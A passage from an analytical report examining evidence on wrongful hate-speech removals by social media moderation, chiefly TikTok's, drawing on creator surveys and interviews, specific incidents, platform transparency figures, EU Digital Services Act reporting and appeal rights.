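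Haimson and colleagues knew what the posts contained only from the participants' descriptions. They also disclose that they are all politically liberal and that none of them is Black, which matters because they decided which removals looked justified. Of the 200 participants who had lost content, 94 named Facebook and only 11 named TikTok. About two-thirds thought the platform had removed their content, 23% blamed a user acting as moderator and 14% did not know. Even those who blamed the platform could not tell whether software or an employee had made the decision.

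Haimson and colleagues cite press reports that in 2019 Facebook researchers studied a proposed system for automatically disabling Instagram accounts and found that it would disable Black users' accounts 50% more often than white users'. Their superiors stopped the research, and the company later introduced similar rules without testing them for racial bias. The 50% figure doesn't separate wrongful from correct decisions, but unlike survey results, it comes from the platform's own data and covers only decisions made by software.

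In a more recent survey, *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities*, Ungless, Markl and Ross (2025) questioned 627 people in Britain who had posted on TikTok. Marginalised respondents often felt that the platform had censored posts that broke no rule. The team recruited respondents through Prolific in 2023 and 2024 and excluded another 200 who failed at least one of three simple attention checks.

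Ungless and colleagues asked respondents how often they had posted about each of 13 topics, including hate speech, minority experience and slurs that people use about themselves, and how often TikTok had removed or suppressed those posts. Asking about posting frequency provides some of the missing information needed to estimate what share of posts were removed or suppressed, although few people can remember how many videos they have made on a subject.

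The survey included only 45 Black and 20 transgender respondents, which limits what it can establish about particular groups. If half of a group reported a removal, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points for the Black respondents and 22 for the transgender respondents, before allowing for any bias in who signed up. Ungless and colleagues also acknowledge that the word "censorship" may have influenced the answers. They gave a video with very few views as an example of possible suppression, so some respondents may have counted videos that were just unpopular as suppressed.

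They also asked why TikTok might censor a post that broke no rule, and offered six explanations:

- other users had reported it;
- the software had not learned the rules;
- the software had made a one-off mistake;
- TikTok had trained the software on stricter, unpublished rules;
- moderators had stricter, unpublished rules;
- moderators had followed their own opinions.

All six look the same to the creator. Only the second and third are software errors in the ordinary sense, and a removal under a secret rule might be correct by the standard the platform actually applies.

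### What creators describe in interviews

Interviews can show what it is like to receive a false positive, but they cannot measure how common false positives are. For *Honestly, I Think TikTok has a Vendetta Against Black Creators*, Harris, Johnson and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 Black TikTok creators with between 5,300 and 513,000 followers. They recruited most participants through hashtags and sounds popular with Black creators, and stopped recruiting in September 2022, when new interviews were repeating the same themes.

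Many of the 12 had received at least one violation notice that they considered false, most often for hate speech, harassment and bullying, or nudity. Kenan Clark, a comedian, said that his videos were flagged as hate speech whenever he used African American English or Black slang, while people who really were hateful went unchecked. His account fits the experiments on dialect, but he had not posted the same joke in standard English for comparison, so the subject of his comedy may have contributed.

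Another creator, Sadé Kammen, said TikTok flagged her videos for different violations as her surroundings changed. When she taught surfing, it flagged them for nudity and other sexual content. When she later filmed her daily life as an advocate for homeless people, it flagged them for "dangerous activity", usually when homeless people appeared. Neither is a hate-speech rule, but a system that had learned to treat a setting or a kind of person as a sign of a violation would likely produce this pattern.

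Creators whose videos were removed also lost viewers while they waited for an appeal, and one had to ask followers to send TikTok repeated requests before it restored a video. Darius Scott, a comedian with two accounts of about half a million followers each, said he had won every appeal but still feared that the violations would add up to a ban. Imani Barbarin, a disability advocate, had decided not to earn money directly from any social media platform, because viewers who disliked her opinions might get her videos or profile taken down. She relied on donations and speaking engagements instead.

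Several creators also had to remove racist comments from their own pages. They believed that TikTok made both kinds of error, flagging their videos too readily and missing the abuse in the comments.

In *Why Can't Black Women Just Be?*, Williams, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten Black women and non-binary creators recruited between March and July 2024. They chose the ten from 30 applicants, turning away those who had never experienced shadowbanning (unannounced reduced visibility) or had only recently started posting. One interviewee said that TikTok had marked her dancing as inappropriate although she was fully dressed, while more sexual dances by others went viral.

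That was a sensible choice for a study of what shadowbanning feels like, but it means that the number of participants who reported it doesn't indicate how common it is. Duffy and Meisner, in *Platform governance at the margins*, likewise chose their 30 interviewees for belonging to a marginalised group or working in a stigmatised genre. Without interviews with similar creators from other groups, such studies can neither confirm nor refute that Black creators fare worse. Still, when independent teams keep hearing of the same kinds of error, researchers have good reason to test for them.

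### How users infer reduced visibility

Platforms notify creators when they remove a post, but often not when they reduce its visibility, so creators look for signs of it. The Conversation reports a survey of 1,006 social media users in which 9.2% said that a platform had shadowbanned them. Most had probably inferred this, because platforms seldom confirm individual shadowbans.

Creators have developed ways to check whether TikTok is holding back a video. In the interviews by Harris and colleagues, Kendra Keeter-Gray described waiting about five minutes after posting. If nobody had watched, she tried to copy the video's link, and the app sometimes showed that the video was under review, though TikTok had not notified her. The most likely explanation is TikTok's routine check of uploads before publication, but to the creator it looks like a punishment with no stated reason.

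Kimmy, who reviews books, distinguished this from a shadowban, in which the link works but nobody seems to see the video. She used a second account to look for her own posts. Other users look for each other's posts. Researchers at the University of Michigan School of Information found people from different marginalised groups testing one another's suspicions and comparing results, which the researchers call "collaborative algorithm investigation" (*Shadowbanning*, 2024).

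If several other accounts cannot find a video that its author can see, something is hiding it, but this test does not show what or why. Low view counts are much weaker evidence of restriction. Suppose one unrestricted video in 20 gets almost no views because the first few viewers scroll past. A creator who posts 200 videos a year will have about ten of these, and may notice the ones about racism more than the others.

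The same figures can also fit several explanations. Donnell, who makes videos about religion and society, noticed that TikTok did not promote his videos when he mentioned his Instagram account or the launch of his YouTube channel. TikTok may hold back videos that advertise its rivals, or viewers may not enjoy them. To separate these explanations, he would need many pairs of videos that differed only in whether they mentioned his other accounts.

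Mayworm and colleagues study folk theories, the explanations users create for moderation they can't see or that seems to contradict the rules. One of the best known is the "identity strainer" theory, the idea that TikTok's recommendations filter out marginalised people. All 12 creators whom Harris and colleagues interviewed believed some version of it. Their agreement shows how far trust had fallen, but it doesn't amount to 12 independent observations, because some based their belief partly or wholly on what had happened to other creators.

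Platforms' public statements have made the guessing worse. Instagram, TikTok, Facebook and X have all distanced themselves from the word "shadowbanning" or denied that they do it, though most platforms admit to "demoting" some content. Kojah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recount in *Dialing it Back* that Instagram began showing users in December 2022 whether their posts were eligible for recommendation. That is much better evidence than a low view count, but users still cannot tell from it whether the judgement was right.

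Kojah and colleagues used diaries and interviews to follow eight creators who were women, pole dancers, plus-size or LGBTQ. The creators spent unpaid time working out what had gone wrong, changing their posts and helping one another, but this did not make their income secure. For most of them the disputed content was probably nudity or sexual expression, so the study is better evidence of how uncertain visibility burdens creators than of how hate-speech detection performs.

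In China, researchers interviewed 21 queer creators and viewers on Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese counterpart to TikTok. These participants also suspected that the platform suppressed queer content, but they had less to guess about because Douyin's moderators sometimes told them the reason directly. They blamed state-led homophobia as well as company policy. If a platform intends to suppress queer content, removing it is not a false positive, however discriminatory the policy is.

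### Three incidents at TikTok and the company's explanations

In a few cases outsiders know more about the cause, because documents leaked or TikTok gave an explanation. Ungless and colleagues cite one from 2019, when the news site Netzpolitik reported on leaked documents showing that TikTok's moderators deliberately suppressed videos featuring disabled people. A creator who noticed the drop in views might well have blamed the algorithm, but human moderators were following an instruction.

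The second incident came during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020. Black creators were already angry with TikTok. Fortune (2020) reported that on 19 May, before Floyd's death, many had changed their profile pictures to a raised fist and urged others to unfollow users who did not support them. At the end of the month, people uploading videos saw a count of zero views beside the hashtags #BlackLivesMatter and #GeorgeFloyd, and many concluded that TikTok was blocking the subject.

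TikTok said that a technical fault had affected only the numbers on the upload screen, and there is good support for this. A reporter for Refinery29 (2020) found that the hashtags were still searchable and that their counts looked accurate everywhere else in the app. Shen reported for the technology site Abacus that, according to TikTok, the fault also affected unrelated words, including "cats" and "hello". TikTok executives Pappas and Chikumbu (2020) wrote in *A message to our Black community* that videos with the two hashtags had by then received well over two billion views.

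On this evidence, the 2020 fault was not a false positive, because no system had classified the videos as hateful. Users did see a zero, but they drew the wrong conclusion from it. Checking a neutral hashtag would have helped them, though few people would run such a check during a protest. Pappas and Chikumbu nevertheless apologised to Black users who had felt unsafe or suppressed, and promised to invest in moderation and a clearer appeals process.

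The third incident did involve hate-speech detection. In July 2021 Ziggi Tyler, a Black creator with more than 340,000 followers, was editing his profile in TikTok's Creator Marketplace, a trial service that connected creators with sponsors. Smith (2021) reports in *TikTok's algorithm misreads creator's pro-Black profile as a threat* that the service rejected "Black Lives Matter", "Black success" and "I am a Black man" as inappropriate but accepted "supporting white supremacy".

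When viewers asked Tyler to try other groups, he typed "Asian lives matter", "Latino lives matter" and "Arab lives matter", and the service approved all three, according to TheGrio's *TikTok algorithm stops user from posting about BLM in viral video* (2021). Researchers use the same kind of word-swap test, and anyone with access to the service could have repeated his.

TikTok apologised and said it had fixed the error. In a statement published by The Daily Dot, it blamed hate-speech protections that had been wrongly set to ignore word order. According to Jezebel, the company told the news site Recode that the filter had reacted to "Black" together with "audience", because "audience" contains "die". A filter meant to catch threats against Black people might reasonably look for "Black" near "die", but if it ignores word order and also searches inside words, it will flag someone who makes videos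 for a Black audience.

This explanation accounts for much of what Tyler found. "Asian lives matter" would pass if the list had no similar entry for Asian people. But "I am a Black man" doesn't contain "die", so either "audience" still appeared elsewhere in his profile or another rule also applied. The explanation also doesn't show why "supporting white supremacy" was accepted, a separate failure to catch hate.

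This is the clearest false positive for hate speech among the cases here, because the test was recorded on video, the company admitted the error and both sides agree that software made it. However, the error involved a line of text in a business profile and did not lead to the removal of any video. In the 2022 interviews, a creator of vegan videos made a similar complaint to Harris and colleagues. She said TikTok wouldn't let her title a live stream "Black vegan chat", and she suspected the word "Black" was the reason. Her case has no published comparison, and TikTok did not admit an error.

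### Warnings that TikTok removed

Some errors come from misreading the text, as when a filter finds "die" in "audience". Others may occur even when the software recognises everything correctly, because it does not take account of why the material is there. Haimson and colleagues cite the case of Carolyn Wysinger, an activist and podcast host who criticised a racist post on Facebook. Facebook removed her reply as hate speech and warned her of a longer ban if she posted it again. It is unclear whether software or a moderator made that decision.

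In two recent cases, TikTok also mistook a warning for the harm it described, though neither was a hate-speech removal. In the first, TikTok removed a Full Fact video on avoiding misinformation, and the charity's appeal failed. TikTok said automated systems had identified the violation, and it lifted the strike only after staff completed a short quiz on the rules. After Full Fact published its complaint in April 2026, TikTok reinstated the video and called the removal a moderation error.

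The second video was by Sam Illingworth, who writes a newsletter about AI. On 15 September 2026 he posted a warning about a trend in which people shared sinister pictures of the Cat in the Hat outside homes and schools. Some of the pictures were AI-generated, some carried threats, and police had arrested teenagers in several American states. TikTok removed his video for breaking its guidelines. He appealed and TikTok restored it within a couple of hours, but Illingworth writes in *Your Own Record Will Not Save You* (2026) that it had lost its momentum by then.

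Illingworth argues that the system correctly detected the many threats against children in his video, and that the mistake came afterward. This is plausible, but he is inferring it from the result, and he doesn't know whether a person watched the video before TikTok removed it. In Full Fact's case, TikTok said the flag was automated, but the charity couldn't find out whether a person had considered its appeal.

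An anti-racist who quotes abuse to condemn it faces the same difficulty. The two cases make it more plausible that such errors still happen on TikTok in 2026, but they do not show how often. Both authors had an audience and a professional reason to publish a complaint. Someone with 200 followers whose reply to a racist is removed may leave no public record of it.

### Coordinated false reporting

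Some suspicious removals start with user reports rather than the platform's own detection. A group that dislikes a creator can agree to report that creator's video together. The AI Incident Database's *TikTok content creators of marginalized groups* records an allegation from December 2020 that trolls had used TikTok's reporting system in this way. The entry is based on a single report.

Creators often describe problems with user reports. Several told Harris and colleagues that a video could be removed again after a successful appeal if enough people kept reporting it, particularly if it discussed marginalised identities or had annoyed someone with a large following. One creator interviewed by Williams and colleagues had stopped livestreaming to avoid false reports. Another, who ran a family-friendly account and an adult account for her costumes, said that viewers reported the family-friendly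 one for nudity far more.

Creators can rarely see who reported a video, or whether anyone did. A removal that follows hostile comments can look like the result of a mass-reporting campaign, but the video may have attracted the comments and triggered the detection software independently. In the second survey by Haimson and colleagues, three of the 207 participants blamed mass reporting. That is too few to estimate how common it is, and other participants may have been mass-reported without knowing it.

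In April, TikTok (2026) rejected the allegation in reply to an article about "mass-reporting services". It said the article's only evidence that such services exist was a few anecdotal opinions, and that TikTok acts on violations of its rules, "not the number of reports we have received". It also said it reviews a video when users report it.

Both sides could be right, because more reports may lead to more reviews even if the number of reports doesn't influence any single review. Suppose each review of a particular harmless video has a 2% chance of wrongly removing it. If 20 reports led to 20 independent reviews, the chance of at least one removal would be 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. If TikTok combined the reports into one review, the chance would stay at 2%. TikTok didn't say in its reply which it does, and outsiders can't settle the dispute without records that link reports, reviews and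 outcomes.

When false reports do succeed, it can be unclear whether the removal counts as an automated error. The software may have correctly cleared the video before a tired moderator removed it. Or the software may have judged the video again after the reports, as Kuaishou's did in its experiment on videos with more than five reports. The creator receives the same notice in either case.

### Coded spelling and self-censorship

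Many creators pre-emptively replace or disguise words they expect to trigger automated moderation, a habit known as algospeak. The best-known example is "le$bean" for "lesbian". For *You Can (Not) Say What You Want*, researchers interviewed 19 TikTok creators about why they use algospeak. The creators tried to predict how the software would classify a video while making sure that their intended audience could still find it. They considered TikTok's moderation random, inaccurate, blind to context and biased against marginalised communities.

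These creators were interviewed because they used coded language, so their low opinion of the moderation is unsurprising. Their belief that a word will be flagged may also be outdated or may never have been true. Even a mistaken belief does harm, because a lesbian who disguises the word "lesbian" to keep TikTok from flagging it has changed how she speaks about herself. In related interviews, creators said that the substitutions often got in the way of making good videos.

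Coded language also excludes people who do not know the code. In 2023 some TikTok users wrote "mascara" to mean sexual assault. The actress Julia Fox took one such post literally, left a comment that seemed callous, and later apologised. Someone searching for support under the ordinary term may not find such videos.

Black users have turned to slang, emoji and spare accounts to keep discussing racism on Facebook, according to press reports that Haimson and colleagues cite. Supporters of the Palestinians post a watermelon instead of the Palestinian flag, partly because they expect Facebook to suppress it. The watermelon is also a political symbol in its own right, so its popularity is not a measure of how often platforms remove the flag.

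Self-censorship also makes a filter look more accurate than it is. Suppose a filter would flag 50 of a group's 1,000 harmless videos in a year, but creators disguise the risky words in 40 of those 50. The filter now flags only ten, so its measured false-positive rate falls from 5% to 1%, even though it is as likely as before to flag the undisguised words.

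## What platforms publish about their own mistakes

TikTok, Meta and YouTube hold evidence that creators lack, including the removed videos, the scores that led to each removal and the outcome of every appeal. They publish a small part of this evidence as totals. The totals cover millions of decisions, while the surveys and interviews cover a few hundred people, but the company that made the decisions usually also decides what counts as a mistake.

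### TikTok's worldwide figures

TikTok removed 184,012,576 videos worldwide between January and March 2026, according to IT-Online. Automation took down 178,014,154 of them, or 96.7%, and TikTok restored 8,838,710 after further review. The restoration rate (videos restored divided by videos removed in the same period) was about 4.8%. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter, over 97% of them by automation.

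TikTok's first-quarter removals were about 0.5% of uploads, which implies roughly 37 billion uploads. It removed and then restored about one upload in 4,200. TikTok could hardly operate with a much higher error rate, because if its software wrongly removed even 0.5% of harmless videos, those mistakes would equal its current total removals.

Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* gives the figures for the previous quarter, which allow a comparison.

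| | October to December 2025 | January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 175,302,085 | 184,012,576 |
| Removed by automation | 152,580,933 (87.0%) | 178,014,154 (96.7%) |
| Removed in other ways | 22,721,152 | 5,998,422 |
| Restored | 8,360,780 (4.8%) | 8,838,710 (4.8%) |

Automation's share of removals rose by almost ten percentage points in three months, but the restoration rate hardly changed. If the software had been much less accurate than the people whose work it took over, that rate should have risen. This is weak evidence, though, because a video restored in March may have been removed in December, and TikTok may have changed what it classes as automated.

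TikTok uses its restoration rate as a measure of accuracy. In its April 2026 reply about mass reporting, it said it had restored fewer than 5% of removed videos. The rate is better read as a minimum estimate of mistaken removals, since creators who never appeal seldom get their videos back. It also varies by country. Diplomat Nepal (2026) reports 61,992 restorations and 1,961,698 removals in Nepal in the first quarter, a rate of 3.2%. The lower rate may mean that TikTok made fewer mistakes there or that fewer Nepalis challenged them.

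### What European law requires

The DSA requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also break these down by official language. At first each company chose its own indicators. The European Commission then issued common templates, which apply to data from 1 July 2025. The first reports in the new format came out in early 2026.

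Under the instructions, reproduced by the legal database Lexaris, platforms report the accuracy, precision and recall of automated removals, with separate rows for each type of moderation system, and explain their method. They count a video with German speech and English subtitles as German if the speech breaks the rule, as English if the subtitles do, and as both if they break it equally. The language figures exclude violations that appear only in the picture, so a hate symbol that the software misread would not count in any language.

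Platforms must report how many actions they took under each category of rule, but the instructions require them to report accuracy for each system, not for each rule. A company whose software enforces many rules at once can therefore comply without publishing an error rate for hate speech.

In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined the first harmonised reports from eight large platforms. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube had broken their figures down by country instead of by language. TikTok's figure for Germany therefore mixes posts in German, Turkish and Arabic, and cannot show whether the software does worse in one of those languages.

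### How accurate is "97.6% correct"?

TikTok's 112 million removals in the EU in the second half of 2025, 93.8% of them automated, came with a claim about accuracy. Social Media Today quotes the company as saying that 97.6% of automated decisions were "confirmed as correct". Taken at face value, these figures imply the following number of mistakes:

112 million × 93.8% ≈ 105 million automated removals

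105 million × 2.4% ≈ 2.5 million wrongful removals

That is nearly 14,000 mistakes a day, across all of TikTok's rules. Most of them probably had nothing to do with hate speech, and the total covers livestreams, advertisements, product listings and comments as well as videos. In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million items, 94.1% of them automatically, according to Social Media Today. If the error rate stayed at 2.4%, the software made another 2.3 million mistakes.

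Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok reported taking about 259 million actions on its own initiative in the second half of 2025, a total that can include reduced visibility and account restrictions as well as removals. If software alone took nine in ten of these actions and erred equally often, it would have made about 5.6 million mistakes.

All these estimates depend on what "confirmed" means. TikTok's sentence does not make clear who confirmed the decisions, and the company has changed its definition of accuracy before. In its *DSA Transparency report* for September 2023, TikTok defined accuracy as the share of appealed videos and advertisements that it did not reinstate, which was about 94%. In the following quarter's report, it used the share of all automated decisions that nobody had overturned, and the reported figure rose to 98.6%.

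The new definition could account for the whole improvement. Suppose software removes 1,000 videos, creators appeal 100 removals, and TikTok restores six videos. The error rate is 6% under the old definition and 0.6% under the new one, because the 900 removals that nobody challenged now count as correct.

A platform's error rate also depends on which decisions it counts. In the last quarter of 2023, TikTok reinstated 945,095 videos, advertisements and livestreaming permissions in the EU, equal to about 7% of the content it had removed and the features it had suspended. Yet it reported an error rate of 1.4%, which covered only automated decisions and included videos that TikTok had restricted but left online. These restrictions outnumbered removals by almost five to one. TikTok also warned that reinstatements and removals in the same quarter do not match exactly, because some appeals concern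 earlier decisions.

If TikTok still uses the 2023 definition, 2.5 million is the minimum number of errors. If it now has people recheck a random sample of removals, the figure is an estimate of all errors, including those nobody appealed.

TikTok reported a recall of 93.8%, exactly the share of removals that it attributes to automation. The match suggests that TikTok calculated recall by dividing automated removals by all removals. True recall would also include in the total the violations that nobody found.

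The 91.8% accuracy figure evidently does not describe ordinary uploads. The published precision and recall imply about 25 wrongful removals and 66 missed violations for every 1,000 correct removals. At 91.8% accuracy, those 91 errors correspond to about 1,110 test items, of which 1,066, or about 96%, broke a rule. On TikTok as a whole, the share is tiny, so the figures cannot give the false-positive rate on ordinary uploads.

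### Did TikTok become less accurate?

TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reported an accuracy rate of 99.2% on 27.8 million removals for the first half of 2025. The later rate of 97.6% makes it look as if the error rate tripled in half a year, from 0.8% to 2.4%.

But the two reports count different things. The total for the second half of the year was four times as large, and it included comments for the first time, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Software that reads a short comment by itself may have little context. If removals of everything else had stayed at 27.8 million, with 0.8% of them wrong, an error rate of about 2.9% on the remaining 84 million would produce the new average with no decline in how TikTok judged videos. The new templates also arrived between the two reports, so the method may have changed as well. The figures therefore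 don't show whether TikTok's video moderation got worse.

### Figures on hate speech alone

A low overall error rate can hide a very high one for hate speech. If 2% of TikTok's 105 million automated removals were for hate speech and one in five of those was wrong, that would be 420,000 mistakes. Overall precision would still be 97.6% if 2% of the other removals were wrong.

TikTok's older European reports group hate speech with other violations, so their figures don't isolate it. In the last quarter of 2023, the company attributed 2,163,533 removals to the combined category, "Safety & Civility". Software made 38% of these removals, compared with 49% of all removals under the Community Guidelines. Neither percentage measures how often the software was wrong, but the difference is consistent with TikTok's statement that people decide more of the cases that need context.

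TikTok has published a separate report on hate speech under the EU's code of conduct on illegal hate speech, which became part of the DSA framework in January 2025. Social Media Today gives the report's main figures for the second half of that year. Users filed 56,549 reports of illegal hate speech about 30,128 items, and the median time to act was 3.05 hours. TikTok reviewed 88.7% of flagged content within 24 hours, and 96.3% of the content it removed for rule-breaking came down before any user reported it. These figures measure speed and how much TikTok finds by itself, and a platform could improve all of them by removing more content on suspicion.

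The code also provides for an outside test. Between early November and mid-December 2025, non-profit and public bodies with expertise in hate speech notified Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube of content they believed was illegal, and checked whether the platforms reviewed most of it within 24 hours. According to the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026), the platforms met the deadline for most notices, but all except X classed a significant share of the cases as disputed or as errors.

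The Commission attributes many of the "errors" to experts using the wrong reporting channel, so not all of them reflect disagreement between experts and platforms about what hate speech is. The remaining disputes support the point that an error rate depends on who judges. The exercise provides little evidence about false positives, because the experts reported only material they considered hateful. Nobody submitted harmless videos, such as counter-speech, to see whether the platforms would remove them.

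### Why the California filing has no hate-speech figures

A 2022 California law would have filled part of this gap. It required large social media companies to tell the state's attorney general how they defined categories such as hate speech, harassment and disinformation, and how often they acted on each. TikTok's count of its US hate-speech removals in late 2023 comes from a filing under that law.

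X sued, arguing that the law violated the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as restrict it. In September 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X on the content categories. It reasoned that making a company report on "hate speech" under a heading chosen by the state forces it to take a public position on a contested political question. The court treated this differently from requiring a company to disclose plain commercial facts, such as the terms of a contract.

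TikTok's *Terms of Service Report* (2026) cites that decision and the final judgment that followed as the reason it omits the categories. The rest of the law still applies, and the ruling does not forbid TikTok from publishing the figures voluntarily.

### Meta and YouTube

Meta's method is easier to interpret than TikTok's. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people re-examine samples of content the company acted on and label each item as violating or not. A second person may check the label, and a third settles disagreements. The samples can include posts that nobody appealed, so they can reveal mistakes that a count of restored posts would miss, but not mistakes that the labellers repeat.

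Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first results, with precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Meta summarised this as about one removal in ten being a mistake. It also said that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. These figures can both be true because the first is a share of removals and the second is a share of hundreds of billions of posts. Even 0.1% of 100 billion posts would be 100 million.

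Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* puts average precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the end of June 2026. Averages can hide sudden failures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) acknowledges that a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in the last quarter of 2025.

Platforms' reports under the DSA show something different. The figures below, which Trujillo and colleagues collected, cover the second half of 2025. YouTube's figures exclude advertisements.

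| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| YouTube | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Instagram's error rate is 3% in the European reports but could be as high as 13% in Meta's worldwide figures for part of the same period. The European reports cover automated moderation, while the worldwide figures also include decisions by people. This may explain some of the gap, as may a difference in method. If 8% of TikTok's automated removals were wrong, which was Instagram's worldwide rate in mid-2026, the estimate of TikTok's mistakes would rise from 2.5 million to 8.4 million. There is no evidence that TikTok's true rate is that high, but the estimate depends heavily on a definition that TikTok has not made clear.

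YouTube has the lowest precision in the table, with about one automated flag in seven wrong. A recall of 0.15% would mean that its software caught only three in every 2,000 violations. Nearly all its errors would then be misses, so an accuracy of 98.9% implies that about 1.1% of the test items broke a rule. A program that never flagged anything would have had the same accuracy. This reconstruction is approximate because YouTube published only ranges, but it suggests that YouTube tested its software on something close to ordinary content. TikTok's figures describe material that was almost all rule-breaking, so the two platforms' accuracy rates are hardly comparable.

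YouTube's figure for the violations its software finds seems implausibly low, given that Google's *Transparency Center* reports more than 20.7 million videos removed in the second half of 2025. The figure may count only violations that the software removed without any human involvement.

Meta is more open than TikTok about its hate-speech enforcement. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* has a separate page for hateful conduct, which shows how much content was acted on, appealed and restored. Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of such content in early 2025, the fewest since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Meta had just stopped searching proactively for all but the most serious violations, so the drop does not mean that users posted less hate. Meta's headline precision figures, however, cover all its rules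 together rather than hate speech alone.

### The public database of decisions

The DSA also requires platforms to send the European Commission a statement of reasons for each moderation decision, and the Commission publishes these statements in a database. Trujillo and colleagues collected all 630 million statements that the eight platforms filed for the second half of 2025. TikTok filed 169 million of them, and software alone made about 91% of those decisions.

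The records describe decisions but do not include the content or the user's name. Outsiders can count TikTok's automatic removals, but they cannot watch the removed videos to check whether they were hateful.

Even counting removals by category requires care. The European Commission database lists the May 2026 harassment removal mentioned earlier under "Illegal or harmful speech", so a researcher who added up that category would not be counting hate speech alone. The explanation in that record attributes the decision to a report that the content broke TikTok's rules. But the field for the source of the information reads "Own voluntary initiative", so anyone using that field to study mass reporting would miss this case.

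Trujillo and colleagues found larger discrepancies when they compared the database with the platforms' reports, which should describe the same decisions.

- TikTok recorded 169 million actions on its own initiative in the database and 259 million in its report. It filed no records on 36 days, and the median delay between a decision and its record was 17.6 days.
- Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but did not label any of their database records as fully automated.
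- YouTube reported about 30 million actions against users' content on its own initiative but recorded only 170,000 in the database.
- X recorded practically all its decisions as taken without automation on the day of posting, which the researchers consider implausible.

TikTok's records were nevertheless the most complete of the eight. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that different teams within a company prepare the records and the report, and that they interpret the same legal terms differently. This would explain the mismatches without any intent to mislead, but nobody outside the company could tell which number is right.

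Another study of the database, *Trading nuance for scale?*, found that automated decisions tend to be faster than manual ones and to apply uniformly across countries, while manual decisions more often apply only in particular territories. This could mean that software misses local differences in meaning, or simply that platforms automate the easy cases and leave those that depend on national law to people. The study criticises the DSA for not requiring platforms to record the language of the moderated content. Without that information, nobody can use the database to find out whether speakers of smaller languages lose more posts.

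### Fewer moderators

TikTok's EU moderation workforce has shrunk as automation has grown. The company reported 6,354 moderators for the EU in October 2024 and 3,738 in its August 2026 report, a fall of 41%, according to Social Media Today. Much of the fall came after December 2024, when Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok's latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth* puts the number at 5,807. The latest figure is 64 higher than the one before it. The number of users grew over the same period, and TikTok went from about 27,000 monthly EU users per moderator at the end of 2024 to about 51,000 in the first half of 2026.

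TikTok gives several reasons for relying more on software. In its California filing, it says that automation spares moderators distressing material, and that the number of videos moderators removed for shocking and graphic content fell by 60% during 2024. It also says that language models can moderate more precisely, consistently and quickly than people, and that automation frees moderators to work on subjects that need context, including hate speech. When Elton reported on layoffs among its London moderators in November 2026, the company said that algorithms already did 97% of its moderation.

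That percentage is weak evidence that TikTok needs fewer moderators. It counts removals, most of which may be simple, and does not measure how difficult the other 3% are. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told Elton that moderators protect the public from what the algorithms let through. Moderators also clear harmless videos that the software has flagged, and a count of removals omits that work. If each remaining moderator has less time per video, more false positives may survive review. Alternatively, better software may send them fewer doubtful cases. TikTok's published figures do not include the number of flagged videos that moderators cleared, so they do not show which is happening.

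In *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the DSA prescribes no particular resources for moderation. Platforms must enforce their rules diligently, objectively and proportionately, be open about the use and accuracy of automation, and have qualified staff oversee complaints.

### Error rates by group of creator

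None of these reports gives error rates by group of creator, so they can't be used to test the complaint that platforms wrongly remove more content from Black, LGBTQ or disabled users. Under the EU's instructions, platforms should describe how accuracy varies between groups "such as demographic categories", but only where possible. Platforms have a partial excuse, since they seldom know a user's race, sexuality or disability, and guessing these from faces or posts would be intrusive.

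The closest substitute is a comparison of error rates by country. In the last quarter of 2023, TikTok's error rate ranged from 0.4% in Slovakia to 2.8% in Greece. At the time, TikTok counted a decision as an error only if it was overturned, so the higher rate in Greece may reflect more mistakes or just more appeals.

Even if platforms published precision for each group, readers could not tell whether one group loses harmless videos more often than another. Suppose two groups each post a million harmless videos. The platform removes 1,000 videos from the first group, 100 of them wrongly, and 100 from the second, ten of them wrongly. Precision is 90% for both, but the first group loses ten times as many harmless videos. To show this difference, a platform would have to publish each group's false-positive rate, which the EU's instructions list only as optional.

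Outsiders have little chance of calculating a platform's error rate themselves. Removed videos are no longer public, and researchers have had trouble obtaining even public data. In October 2025 the European Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok and Meta had both failed to give researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025).

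## Appeals, outside review and what their outcomes show

When a removal is appealed, someone who did not make the first decision may review the video. In the European Union, that reviewer may work outside the company.

Suppose the Roma student lives in Slovakia and TikTok removes her reply to the politician as hate speech. The DSA entitles her to an explanation, an appeal inside the app and a review by an independent body, and she can also sue.

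### The notice and the appeal inside the app

Article 17 of the DSA, in the text published by the Council of the European Union (2022), requires TikTok to send the student a "clear and specific" statement of reasons no later than the day the removal takes effect. A platform owes the same explanation when it demotes a post, stops payments for it or suspends an account. The statement must cover:

- what the platform did and, where relevant, in which countries and for how long;
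- the facts behind the decision, including whether the platform acted on a report or on its own initiative;
- any use of software to find the video or decide about it;
- the law or platform rule that the video supposedly broke, and why;
- the ways to challenge the decision.

If the notice gave only "hate speech" as the reason, the student would have to guess whether TikTok objected to the quoted sentence, the emblem on the lectern or something she said herself. Article 17 requires an explanation as precise "as reasonably possible", which leaves platforms some room to be vague. The article also does little to expose mass reporting, because platforms have to identify who reported a video only where strictly necessary.

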